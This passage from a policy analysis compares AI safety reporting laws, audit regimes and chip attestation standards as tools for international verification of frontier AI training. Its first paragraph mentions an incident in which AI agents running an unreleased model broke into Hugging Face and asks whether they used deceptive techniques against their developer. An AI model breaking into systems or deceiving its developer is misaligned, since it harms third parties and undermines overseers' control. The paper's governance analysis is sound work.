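Whether the break-in at Hugging Face qualifies is also open to legal argument. Most of the OpenAI agents involved were running an unreleased model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. The incident would qualify only if the agents had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, outside a test designed to provoke them, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

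New York is still building the office that will receive these reports. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, and the oversight office opened registration for developers (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). At first, the state may have few people able to question what a developer sends.

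The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers to pay for an annual audit. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Auditors must employ or contract people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

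The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's central section, including the requirement that developers follow their own published frameworks. In the report, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain material deviations, and describe the audit's method and the kinds of information reviewed. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

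The act's access rules limit what the audit can establish. Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents, but the act doesn't expressly entitle them to interview staff or query a model. Developers can also require auditors to read the materials on the premises and restrict their note-taking, which would make it hard for a second auditor to repeat the work. An audit that met only the legal minimum would probably fall short even of AAL-1, which includes hands-on testing.

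The other limit is that developers write much of the criterion themselves. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including the security of unreleased weights, but sets few minimum standards for them. False statements carry a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but even $3 million is only 0.6 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

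The three laws may apply to foreign companies too. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which is effectively every major frontier developer in the world. On that reading, a Chinese company above both thresholds would need an auditor under Illinois's law in 2028, though it might block users there instead.

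Foreign governments get much less from the confidential evidence. Illinois allows officials to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The law doesn't limit that phrase to American entities, but it seems unlikely that the office would send OpenAI's internal risk summaries to the Chinese government. Even sharing among American states is still only a proposal. Narayan suggests adapting a platform that financial regulators already use.

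### The Hiroshima questionnaire and China's filing system

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced the only reporting format designed from the start to work across borders. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, launched a questionnaire for companies to report how they apply the code. The questions cover seven areas, including how a company identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, and the OECD published their answers online.

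The shared format makes it easy to compare companies' answers, but no auditor verifies them. A company that tests rigorously and one that only claims to could submit much the same text. China is not a member of the G7 or the OECD. The framework is useful for verification mainly because governments and companies have already agreed on a list of questions, to which an auditor could later attach evidence.

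In China, rules in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The authorities publish lists of services that have completed the process. Since November 2025, a national standard, GB/T 45654, has set out the basic security requirements, building on a 2024 technical document.

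That earlier document was unusually specific. It listed 31 risks, grouped under breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services. Companies had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them for a test, and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of those. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Assessors also had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which at least 96 percent had to pass.

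Auditors could apply these criteria more easily than most Western ones, because another assessor with the same model and questions could repeat the test. But the criteria mostly measure control over content. A 90 percent pass rate allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for instructions on making a pathogen. The filing rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would miss a case like OpenAI's internal agents, which the American laws at least try to cover.

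China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, GB/T 45081, in 2024, so Chinese and European auditors can already work from the same definitions and clauses. Sharing a standard does not settle whether either government would accept the other's certificates.

| Instrument | Who checks | What they see | What becomes public | What another country could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, with 42006 | A private certifier, preferably accredited | Policies, risk assessments and records within the company's chosen scope | Usually only the certificate | Evidence of a risk-management routine, but not of any model's safety |
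| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office, plus outside evaluators under the code | Technical documentation, model reports and, on demand, the model | A training-data summary and some safety summaries | Confidential evidence, if it has a suitable agreement with the EU |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | State officials, with no required audit | Incident reports and internal-risk summaries | Frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions | The company's own claims, with a legal penalty for lying |
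| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A state office, with no required audit | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports | Much the same as in California | The company's claims, plus anything the office decides to share |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | An independent auditor whom the developer pays | Unredacted documents and other necessary materials | A summary and a redacted audit report | An outsider's signed opinion, without the redacted evidence |
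| Hiroshima reporting framework | Nobody | Not applicable | The company's answers | Comparable descriptions, without verification |
| China's filing system | The Cyberspace Administration and its local offices | Security assessments, test results and information on training data | Lists of approved services | Evidence that a public service passed a content review |

### How much of this reaches the hardware

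These instruments mostly certify processes, although China's filing tests examine a model's answers and the EU can examine the model itself. They establish little about what a developer's chips are running.

Several of these standards and laws also cover hardware. Aviso Consultancy's *System and computing resources* reproduces a control from 42001 under which an organisation documents the computing resources its AI system uses. NIST, the US standards agency, links this control to keeping an inventory of AI systems. The EU's rules and the three state laws depend on a figure for training compute.

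In each case, though, the company writes the record, and small errors can matter. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then reach the American threshold after

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. It would pass the EU's threshold in just under three. A developer that trained a model for 30 days and recorded 28 would appear to fall outside all three state laws, and an auditor who saw only the company's own logs might not notice.

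A legislature has some reason to accept a signed statement from a domestic company, because prosecutors can demand documents, courts can punish false statements, and employees can report their employer to the authorities. A rival government cannot rely on these checks for a foreign company, so it needs a measurement instead.

Legislators may be able to close the gap without starting over. Illinois requires each developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, and an auditor then checks whether the developer follows its framework. If a developer promised in its framework to keep signed attestation records for every chip in its training clusters, the audits that begin in 2028 would cover that promise. The act doesn't require developers to make this promise, and the records would be only as reliable as the security of the chips that signed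 them.

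## The case for building on the security standards chips already carry

Data-center chips already contain parts that can sign such records. Makers added them because cloud customers wanted proof that the machines handling their data were genuine and ran the right code. Some researchers want states to use these parts first, and to design special treaty chips only if they are inadequate. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) argues that advanced AI chips already have much of what verification needs, and that using it would require no back doors and need not compromise users' privacy.

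The standards are public, so Chinese and American engineers can read them equally easily. ISO and IEC have also adopted, as ISO/IEC 25706, the protocol that chips use to report on themselves, according to DMTF (2026), the industry body that wrote it. China already bases national standards on ISO/IEC texts, including ISO/IEC 42001, and may accept this one more readily than a document published only by an American trade group.

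Companies also need these functions for their own business. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes AI supercomputers with almost no spare capacity, where one wrong attestation result can lead operators to condemn hardware worth millions. Operators therefore have a financial reason to prevent false alarms. States would need the same reliability before they could accuse each other of cheating over a failed check.

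Competing firms already build to shared designs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, an open design for a chip's root of trust, according to IOActive (2026), a security company that assesses Caliptra. This is decent evidence that commercial rivals can agree on security hardware, but weaker evidence that the United States and China could, since all four companies are American and none has to plan for another cheating with an intelligence service's help.

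Ruiloba Portilla, a student in a mentored research program, found 84 relevant standards from 19 organisations. The counts are rough because the search and ratings relied on chatbots. A handful of the standards cover most of what is needed.

### Starting the machine

Whatever code runs first on a chip can control everything that loads after it. Secure boot protects this stage by refusing to run code that lacks an approved signature:

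1. The maker creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. It stores the public key on the chip, in memory that nobody can rewrite.
3. It signs each firmware release with the private key.
4. At power-on, permanent code in the chip checks the signature and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. The firmware then checks the next piece of software in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.

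Signed firmware keeps its valid signature after someone finds a security flaw in it, so an attacker could reinstall an old, flawed release. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-center equipment, therefore requires a way to revoke signed firmware.

Secure boot needs no secret on the chip, which makes it fairly simple to build. But it doesn't let an outsider verify that a machine started properly, because a machine that didn't can still report that it did.

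Measured boot adds a record. Before each piece of software runs, the one before it computes its hash and folds that hash into a special register. If the register holds *r*<sub>0</sub> at power-on, and the machine loads firmware *F*<sub>1</sub> and then operating system *F*<sub>2</sub>, the register changes as follows:

*r*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *H*(*F*<sub>1</sub>))

*r*<sub>2</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *H*(*F*<sub>2</sub>))

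The symbol ‖ means that one value follows the other. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so malicious code that loads second cannot erase the evidence that it loaded. A verifier who has the list of hashes can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the register. Measured boot doesn't stop anything from running, so machines often use it together with secure boot.

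NIST's guidance on firmware resilience, SP 800-193, groups these mechanisms under three functions. A platform should protect its firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any corruption that still occurs, and restore a good copy. Recovery mainly helps the machine's owner. Detection matters most to state B, provided the chip reports what it detects to B as well as to A.

### Giving each chip an identity

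A measurement is of little use to B unless B knows which chip produced it. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) gives a chip keys that depend on both the individual device and the software it has loaded. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, describes how a device puts this identity and its measurements into certificates.

During manufacture, each chip receives a random number *U*, its unique device secret. Let *f* be a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The chip derives a new secret for each layer of software from the secret before it and the hash of the layer about to run:

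*c*<sub>1</sub> = *f*(*U*, *H*(*F*<sub>1</sub>))

*c*<sub>2</sub> = *f*(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *H*(*F*<sub>2</sub>))

Before *F*<sub>1</sub> begins, the hardware blocks access to *U* until the next restart. *F*<sub>1</sub> uses *c*<sub>1</sub> to generate its own signing key. It then computes *c*<sub>2</sub>, signs a certificate that ties *F*<sub>2</sub>'s public key to the hash of *F*<sub>2</sub>, erases *c*<sub>1</sub> and passes control to *F*<sub>2</sub>. The maker certifies the earliest key, so a verifier can follow a chain of signatures from the maker to the software now running.

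If A secretly replaces *F*<sub>2</sub> with an altered version, the hash changes, and so do *c*<sub>2</sub> and the signing key. The certificate from *F*<sub>1</sub> then lists the altered version's hash. The altered software cannot sign with the approved version's key because it never receives the secret from which that key is derived.

This holds only while *F*<sub>1</sub> is sound. An attacker who uses a flaw in *F*<sub>1</sub> to extract *c*<sub>1</sub> can impersonate any later layer. But once the maker fixes *F*<sub>1</sub>, its hash changes and the chip derives a new *c*<sub>1</sub>, which the attacker can't calculate without *U*. So a chip can recover from a leaked key without going back to the factory, unless the leaked secret is *U*. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that maintains Caliptra, adds that a chip's buyer can get a new identity instead of inheriting the previous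 owner's.

DICE still depends on what happened in the factory. Anyone who copied *U* as the chip was made could imitate the chip perfectly.

### Reporting, message by message

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is the language in which one component asks another for its identity and measurements. The component that asks is the requester, and the one that answers is the responder. If a server's main processor is questioning a GPU, a full exchange goes roughly like this:

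1. **GET_VERSION.** The processor asks which versions of SPDM the GPU supports, and the GPU answers with VERSION.
2. **GET_CAPABILITIES.** The GPU lists its optional functions in CAPABILITIES, such as whether it can sign its measurements.
3. **NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS.** The processor offers a set of hash and signature methods, and the GPU names its choices in ALGORITHMS.
4. **GET_DIGESTS.** The GPU sends hashes of its certificate chains in DIGESTS. If the processor has seen them before, it can skip the next step.
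5. **GET_CERTIFICATE.** The GPU sends a whole chain in CERTIFICATE, and the processor checks each signature back to the maker.
6. **CHALLENGE.** The processor sends a fresh random number. The GPU replies with CHALLENGE_AUTH, which includes a signature over that number and the earlier messages. This proves that the GPU holds the private key now, and that nobody altered the negotiation on the way.
7. **GET_MEASUREMENTS.** The processor asks for one measurement or all of them, usually with another random number. The GPU returns them in MEASUREMENTS and signs them if asked.
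8. **KEY_EXCHANGE and FINISH.** The two sides agree on a shared secret and use it to encrypt what they send each other afterwards.

The random numbers stop a device from replaying an old, favourable answer. They are 32 bytes long in Intel's definitions of the protocol for the QEMU emulator, so an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing one in advance. The order of messages also matters, because a second, different NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS request might let an attacker switch the device to weaker cryptography halfway through. Test scripts from SANBlaze check that a device rejects or ignores such a request.

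SPDM was designed for components inside a server. State B would be querying A's GPU from another country, through software that A controls. That software can't forge the GPU's signature, but it could forward B's query to a compliant GPU in another building and return that GPU's response instead. B therefore also needs evidence that the GPU that responded is the one doing the work.

Countries would also have to agree on a version of SPDM. ISO and IEC adopted SPDM 1.3.1. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) had already reached 1.4, which supports signatures designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Some of Nvidia's network devices use 1.1, according to NVIDIA (2025). Parties to an agreement could set a minimum version, but a recent one would exclude a lot of installed equipment.

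### Caliptra, a root of trust that anyone can read

Each chip maker used to build its own root of trust and keep the design private, so customers had to trust the most important part of the chip without being able to inspect it. Caliptra's developers publish its firmware and logic design (the code from which engineers produce the circuit) under a licence that lets anyone copy and use them. CHIPS Alliance intends chip makers to adopt this code without modification.

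The block takes up only about a quarter of a square millimetre and produces its DICE certificates within 200 milliseconds of starting. It receives and stores measurements of the code and settings that the rest of the chip loads, and it signs reports on those measurements. It can also sign on behalf of other parts of the chip, including the software that answers SPDM requests.

Caliptra version 1, released in March 2024, covered little beyond measurement and identity, and left updates and recovery to other components. In July 2025, version 2 added an optional subsystem that handles updates and recovery, so one open design can cover all three duties in NIST's guidance. It also introduced post-quantum signatures for Caliptra's own firmware and added hard disks, memory modules and power supplies to the original target devices, which were processors, GPUs, network cards and solid-state drives.

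The CHIPS Alliance lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as committed to using Caliptra. Nvidia contributed to the specification, but its GPUs are not on the list, a significant omission for anyone who wants to verify AI computing.

More recent work may be useful to states. At an October 2026 summit, engineers from Google and AMD were due to present a way for data-center operators and their tenants to install their own identity certificates on a chip (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). The method ties each new key to the chip's existing identity and measured state. After examining a chip, an inspector might use this method to issue their own certificate for it and later recognise the chip without asking its maker. Microsoft and the security company KonaSense were to present a method for measuring each package within a firmware image separately. After an update, a foreign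 reviewer could then reread only the packages that had changed.

Publishing a design doesn't prove that a particular chip contains it. Caliptra's specification doesn't cover certification, how a factory builds the block into a chip, or how the factory protects the device secret from theft during manufacture. It also excludes attacks in which someone opens the chip package.

### Attesting a processor and its GPUs together

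AI companies do most of their computing on GPUs, but a GPU can't provide a complete trusted execution environment on its own. It also needs a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the main processor encrypts and isolates, even from the operator of the physical server. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.

Intel (2026) and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the two halves of the process. Together they work like this:

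1. The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode and restarts it.
2. The Nvidia driver inside the confidential machine opens an SPDM session with the GPU's firmware, and the two agree on keys to encrypt the data that passes between them.
3. Client software collects signed evidence from the processor and from each GPU.
4. Intel's verification service checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPUs' evidence to Nvidia's service.
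5. Nvidia's service compares the GPUs' measurements with its reference values and returns a signed verdict.
6. Intel's service checks Nvidia's signature and puts both results into one signed token. The customer can then release secrets to the machine, such as the key that decrypts a model.

One request can cover up to eight GPUs. Intel's sample token gives each GPU's model and unique identifier, the versions of its driver and start-up firmware, whether secure boot was on, whether debugging was off, and whether the certificates were valid. It contains nothing about what the GPU is computing.

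This process relies heavily on two American companies. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's service doesn't issue a token. Customers can run the GPU check on a local copy of the software, but it still needs Nvidia's reference values and certificate status. A Chinese data center that relied on these services could become unable to prove anything if the US government ordered Nvidia to cut it off.

### How many GPUs this can cover

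Older accounts that treat GPU workloads as not yet verifiable are partly out of date. Ruiloba Portilla wrote in late 2025 that the infrastructure to verify these workloads did not exist in standardised, deployable form, and suggested starting with processors. But Nvidia's white paper had already marked the confidential mode of its Hopper GPUs as generally available in February 2024, so the "deployable" part of the claim no longer held.

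Hopper's standard confidential mode covered only one GPU. A later mode covered eight in one server but left the traffic between them unencrypted on NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts that traffic for up to eight GPUs, though the software came later than the hardware. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user couldn't get NVLink to appear in an eight-GPU confidential machine, and Nvidia said support was still coming. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked.

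Vera Rubin NVL72, the newest generation, extends protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors and encrypts every connection inside it, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production.

A frontier training cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 of these racks, and B would need to know that all of them belonged to the same declared system. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both from Nvidia, told a June conference that binding separate components into one trusted system was still an open problem, as were inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

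Ruiloba Portilla's claim about standardisation was better supported. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for the combined result, so that a customer can read it the same way whichever verifier produced it. The proposal comes from engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, but it is only a draft. It also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data with each other over links such as NVLink. Training a large model depends on such sharing, so the format doesn't yet fit the computing that states most want to check.

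Lost performance looks like a smaller obstacle. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports up to 98 percent of normal performance on eight-GPU Blackwell hardware. In the 14 configurations it lists, output fell by 1 to 7.5 percent, and by about 4 percent on average. NVIDIA tested a finished model answering requests. Training across many racks moves far more data between machines and could slow down more.

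### Grading the hardware

B also needs to know how well a chip protects the keys behind its reports. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard from 2019, grades cryptographic modules, the components that store keys and use them. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and NIST and Canada's cybersecurity centre validate the results. The standard has four levels:

- **Level 1** requires approved algorithms, correctly implemented, and ordinary production-quality parts. Software alone can qualify.
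- **Level 2** adds evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings that show damage, and requires operators to prove that they hold an authorised role.
- **Level 3** requires a strong enclosure and a module that erases its unprotected secrets if someone opens a cover. Operators must identify themselves as individuals, and secret keys may not enter or leave the module unprotected.
- **Level 4** requires the module to detect penetration from any direction and erase its secrets immediately. It must also protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages, and operators need more than one form of identification.

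Level 1 certification would probably give B little assurance, because A has the chip in its own building and unlimited time to attack it. Levels 3 and 4 come closer to addressing that threat. But a certificate covers only the module inside a stated boundary, so a GPU could contain a Level 3 key store and still have a serious flaw elsewhere. Caliptra's developers are also working on validation. Samsung engineers were due to explain at the October summit how a key-management design within Caliptra could meet the FIPS requirements.

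The Open Compute Project's S.O.L.I.D. requirements, published in January 2026, cover much more of the device. Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, lists what a maker should build into servers, accelerators, drives and network equipment. For an AI accelerator, the main points are:

- Makers sign production firmware with a post-quantum method, and the device checks the signature before running the firmware.
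- A root of trust measures everything that affects security, including settings and debugging modes, and the device reports the measurements through SPDM.
- The device refuses to run older firmware in place of newer firmware.
- Nobody can rewrite the firmware after start-up has finished.
- The device encrypts its system memory, and also its link to the server if it sits in another company's data center.
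- The root of trust resists attempts to extract its secrets by observing its power use or disturbing its operation.
- An approved laboratory reviews the design and source code, and the maker publishes a short report.

A complete server also needs a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra. Hummel would like firmware to carry a second signature from the customer, so that the manufacturer couldn't change the firmware alone. Two states might use the same arrangement, with each holding a key, though the requirements don't propose this.

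S.O.L.I.D. has weaknesses as a basis for agreements between states. Hummel asks makers to follow the spirit of the requirements, and calls them practical guidance instead of definite specifications. When a device doesn't meet a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes one company's review service. A cloud company can accept that kind of judgment because it can choose another supplier, but rival states would probably argue over every exception.

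Some requirements also depend on technology that is still being developed. S.O.L.I.D. calls for SPDM 1.5 or later, but in August 2026 CHIPS Alliance was still describing a feature that developers hoped to add to 1.5. Hummel leaves open whether a product needs FIPS 140-3 validation, so an agreement that relied on S.O.L.I.D. would have to name a FIPS level separately.

### What approved code can still do

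| Standard | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The chip starts only firmware with an approved signature. | Whether that firmware is safe. An outsider also needs attestation to know that secure boot was on. |
| Measured boot | Which software loaded, and in what order. | What the software did afterwards. |
| NIST SP 800-193 | A design that follows it can detect and repair corrupted firmware. | Whether a particular chip follows it. |
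| DICE | The signing key belongs to this chip running this software. | Whether someone copied the device secret in the factory. |
| SPDM | A genuine device gave these measurements just now. | Where the device is, and what it is computing. |
| Caliptra | The root of trust has a public design that anyone can inspect. | Whether a given chip contains that design unaltered. |
| Joint processor and GPU attestation | The machine is in confidential mode with approved firmware and drivers. | What the user's program does, and with which data. |
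| FIPS 140-3 | A laboratory tested the protection of the keys to a stated level. | Everything outside the tested module. |
| OCP S.O.L.I.D. | If a reviewer assessed the device against it, how the device compares with a common list of protections. | How serious a gap has to be before a device fails. |

Suppose A has promised not to start any training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations without a safety review. Its developer trains a model for 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, saves it, and a month later trains the saved copy for another 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The model has now had 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training. Every GPU ran approved firmware throughout, and every attestation report was genuine.

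Chipmakers designed confidential computing to protect a customer from the company that runs the servers. In an AI agreement, the customer is the developer under inspection, so the hardware protects the developer's program from interference and hides it from everyone else, including the other party's inspectors.

A could extend the measurements to include the training program. B might then review a program that keeps a signed count of its operations, and accept reports only from machines running that program. This would be progress, because the report would describe the activity that the agreement limits. The report would still not show that A had declared all its chips, or that the model loaded at the start was untrained. The program's hash would also be the same whether A trained the model on poetry or on virology papers, so the report would not distinguish the two unless the program also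 recorded a hash of the data.

B would also need a trustworthy review of the program. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that a hash alone gives no assurance if a state has forced a cloud provider to install compromised software. It recommends a single audit that all customers can rely on, and a public log so that an operator can't secretly install a malicious version. Starting with hardware standards would therefore still require auditors, but their job would be much smaller than auditing a whole company.

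Attestation may also miss changes made after start-up. Nvidia describes it as typically a one-time check when a machine starts, while a training run can last for months. B could ask for new reports at random moments, but a report listing the code a machine loaded may not reveal that an attacker took over that code while it was running. Ruiloba Portilla found only one standard on protecting software as it runs, and rated it of little use for AI verification.

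The same survey found no standard for tamper-evident logs of what a machine has computed, or for how many log entries an inspector should sample and how to recheck them. Engineers know how to build such logs, so the standards are missing partly for lack of demand. Cloud customers pay for proof that nobody has tampered with their programs, but few have had a reason to prove to a foreign government what those programs did.

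## The case for chips that prove or enforce agreed rules

Some researchers want governments to create that demand by having chip makers build in functions designed for agreements between states. They consider today's security features too weak to support those functions. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that chip companies design against commercial threats, which are much milder than an attack by a state. The companies also compromise on security testing to beat competitors to market. Most buyers can't judge how secure a chip is, which makes the problem worse.

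Attestation also leaves a developer free to run an approved training program on Monday, collect the signed report, and run a different program on Tuesday. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) accepts that existing secure hardware may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it, but considers it a stopgap for agreements between states.

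### Records, meters, permits and limits on links

The least intrusive proposal is for chips to sign records of their work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls these records receipts. Suppose three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to a model. Their receipts are combined into one that gives the total, 9 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is then converted into a final receipt showing only that the total is less than 10<sup>24</sup>. State B sees only the final receipt.

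Receipts could also show that something did not happen, such as a forbidden training run. If the receipts for every job in a data center, plus its idle time, add up to the full capacity of its chips, and none of those jobs was a forbidden run, the chips had no capacity left for one. This doesn't work for chips B doesn't know about, or for claims too vague for a machine to check, such as that a model is "safe". For vague claims, B's representative might read the detailed receipts in a supervised room and take away only what they can remember.

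Receipts need a reliable count of operations, and Ansari compares three ways to build the meter. The cheapest would adapt counters already on Nvidia's H100, but these are meant for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. The second would spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Ten thousand of them would use less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors, though Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for protection against physical attack. The third would put a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip.

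Counting becomes harder when thousands of chips pass results back and forth. Petrie and Aarne propose this method:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory, and its count starts at zero.
2. Each chip keeps a log with a separate line for every chip whose work could have affected its data.
3. When a chip sends data, it attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving chip adds any new lines. If both logs have a line for the same chip, it keeps the higher figure.

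In one example, chip 1 performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip 2, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, chip 1 would add the 3,000 it receives to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a separate line for each chip, its log shows 2,000 for chip 1 and 1,000 for chip 2, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data chips normally exchange.

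Splitting a training run in two would not keep a developer under a limit, because the saved model would carry its log and the count would resume where it stopped. But the developer might strip off the log and load the old model as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that an auditor vouch for large files from outside, or that the chips wait before accepting them. They estimate that with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a three-month wait, a developer would need about two and a half years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> by repeated restarts.

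A developer could also train several networks separately and join them afterwards, so that each one looks small. Petrie and colleagues' untested intuition is that this would hurt performance enough for cautious limits to still work.

Offline licensing goes further, because the chip needs a renewed permit to keep working. In outline:

1. The chip produces a random number, which its owner sends to the licensing authority by any route, even on paper.
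2. The authority signs a licence containing that number, an expiry date or an allowance of computation, and the oldest firmware version it will accept.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored inside it. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.
4. The allowance runs down as the chip works. When it runs out, the chip stops or slows to a crawl.

The method relies on expiry because an owner who controls the cables could block a stop signal but can't forge a renewal. In a version from the research organisation RAND, an unlicensed GPU falls to 1 percent of normal performance. Ansari notes that Intel sells a product that unlocks processor features in a similar way.

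The fourth proposal is to limit the links between chips, since frontier training needs thousands of them working closely together. One version would allow fast connections within an approved group of chips but less than 1 gigabyte per second to anything outside it, compared with 900 on an H100's fastest link. Ansari rates this as speculative and reports that newer training methods need about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody has worked out a limit that would stop frontier training but spare legitimate scientific computing, so this proposal looks like the weakest of the four.

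### How flexHEG would work

The most complete design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), combines the functions above in one package. The idea came from the researcher David Dalrymple. Petrie and Aarne describe three main parts.

The **guarantee processor** is a small computer that monitors the AI chip, checks its activity against agreed rules and signs the results. Its designers want it to be open source and much simpler than the AI chip, so that outsiders can inspect it. Ideally it would be about as powerful as one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would let it redo a random sample of the AI chip's calculations and check whether the answers match.

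The **interlock** puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip, so the processor can monitor or block whatever passes without relying on the chip's own reports. A quicker version would reprogram or replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data center. But that card can directly monitor only what enters or leaves the server, and a skilled attacker might falsify what it reads from the chip's memory.

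The interlock also controls which chips can work together:

1. The owner declares which chips will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up its partners' public keys in a local list, or requests them from an outside body that must approve the cluster.
3. It creates a random session key and sends each partner a copy that only that partner can decrypt.
4. The AI chip's outgoing data is unreadable without the session key, so an undeclared chip can't join in.

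Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all data sent over an H100's fastest link would take computation equal to about 3 percent of the chip's capacity.

The **secure enclosure** surrounds both processors. Drilling through its walls might change the electrical resistance of a conductive mesh inside them, which would trigger erasure of the signing keys. The enclosure could also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. An enclosure that reliably shows tampering is enough if states only want proof of past activity, but if they want rules to hold in the future, it has to disable the chip before an attacker can remove them.

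The enclosure is probably the hardest part to build. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls meant to keep tools out. Operators also need to replace broken parts. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the top FIPS 140 rating, all of them security products rather than AI accelerators. They thought states could probably break into even the best enclosures. The protection would then depend on the cost of breaking into each chip, which they couldn't estimate.

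### Three states and one refusal

FlexHEG's rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so changing a rule means installing an update. During assembly, the manufacturer gives each processor the public keys of the states that must approve updates. The processor installs an update only if it has valid signatures from enough different states. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a new rule should need every approver's signature and should expire after, say, three months, so that nobody can stay on old rules indefinitely. A majority could extend the current rules if talks fail.

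Suppose states A, B and C are the approvers. The current rules cap training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and expire on 31 March. In February, A proposes lowering the cap to 10<sup>25</sup>.

1. A and B sign the new rule. C refuses, because its leading company is planning a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.
2. The chips find two valid signatures and need three, so the new rule takes effect nowhere, including in A and B.
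3. C signs a three-month extension of the old rules. An extension needs two signatures, and A and B withhold theirs.
4. When the clock in each guarantee processor passes the end of 31 March, the chips fall back to a permanent set of baseline rules.
5. Small clusters can still run anything, and large data centers can still run models that the approvers have certified as safe. C's company can't begin its training run, but A's and B's companies can't begin large runs either.

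| Who signs the new rule | Who signs the extension | Rules from 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Nobody needs to | The new cap of 10<sup>25</sup> |
| A and B | C and either A or B | The old cap of 10<sup>26</sup>, for three more months |
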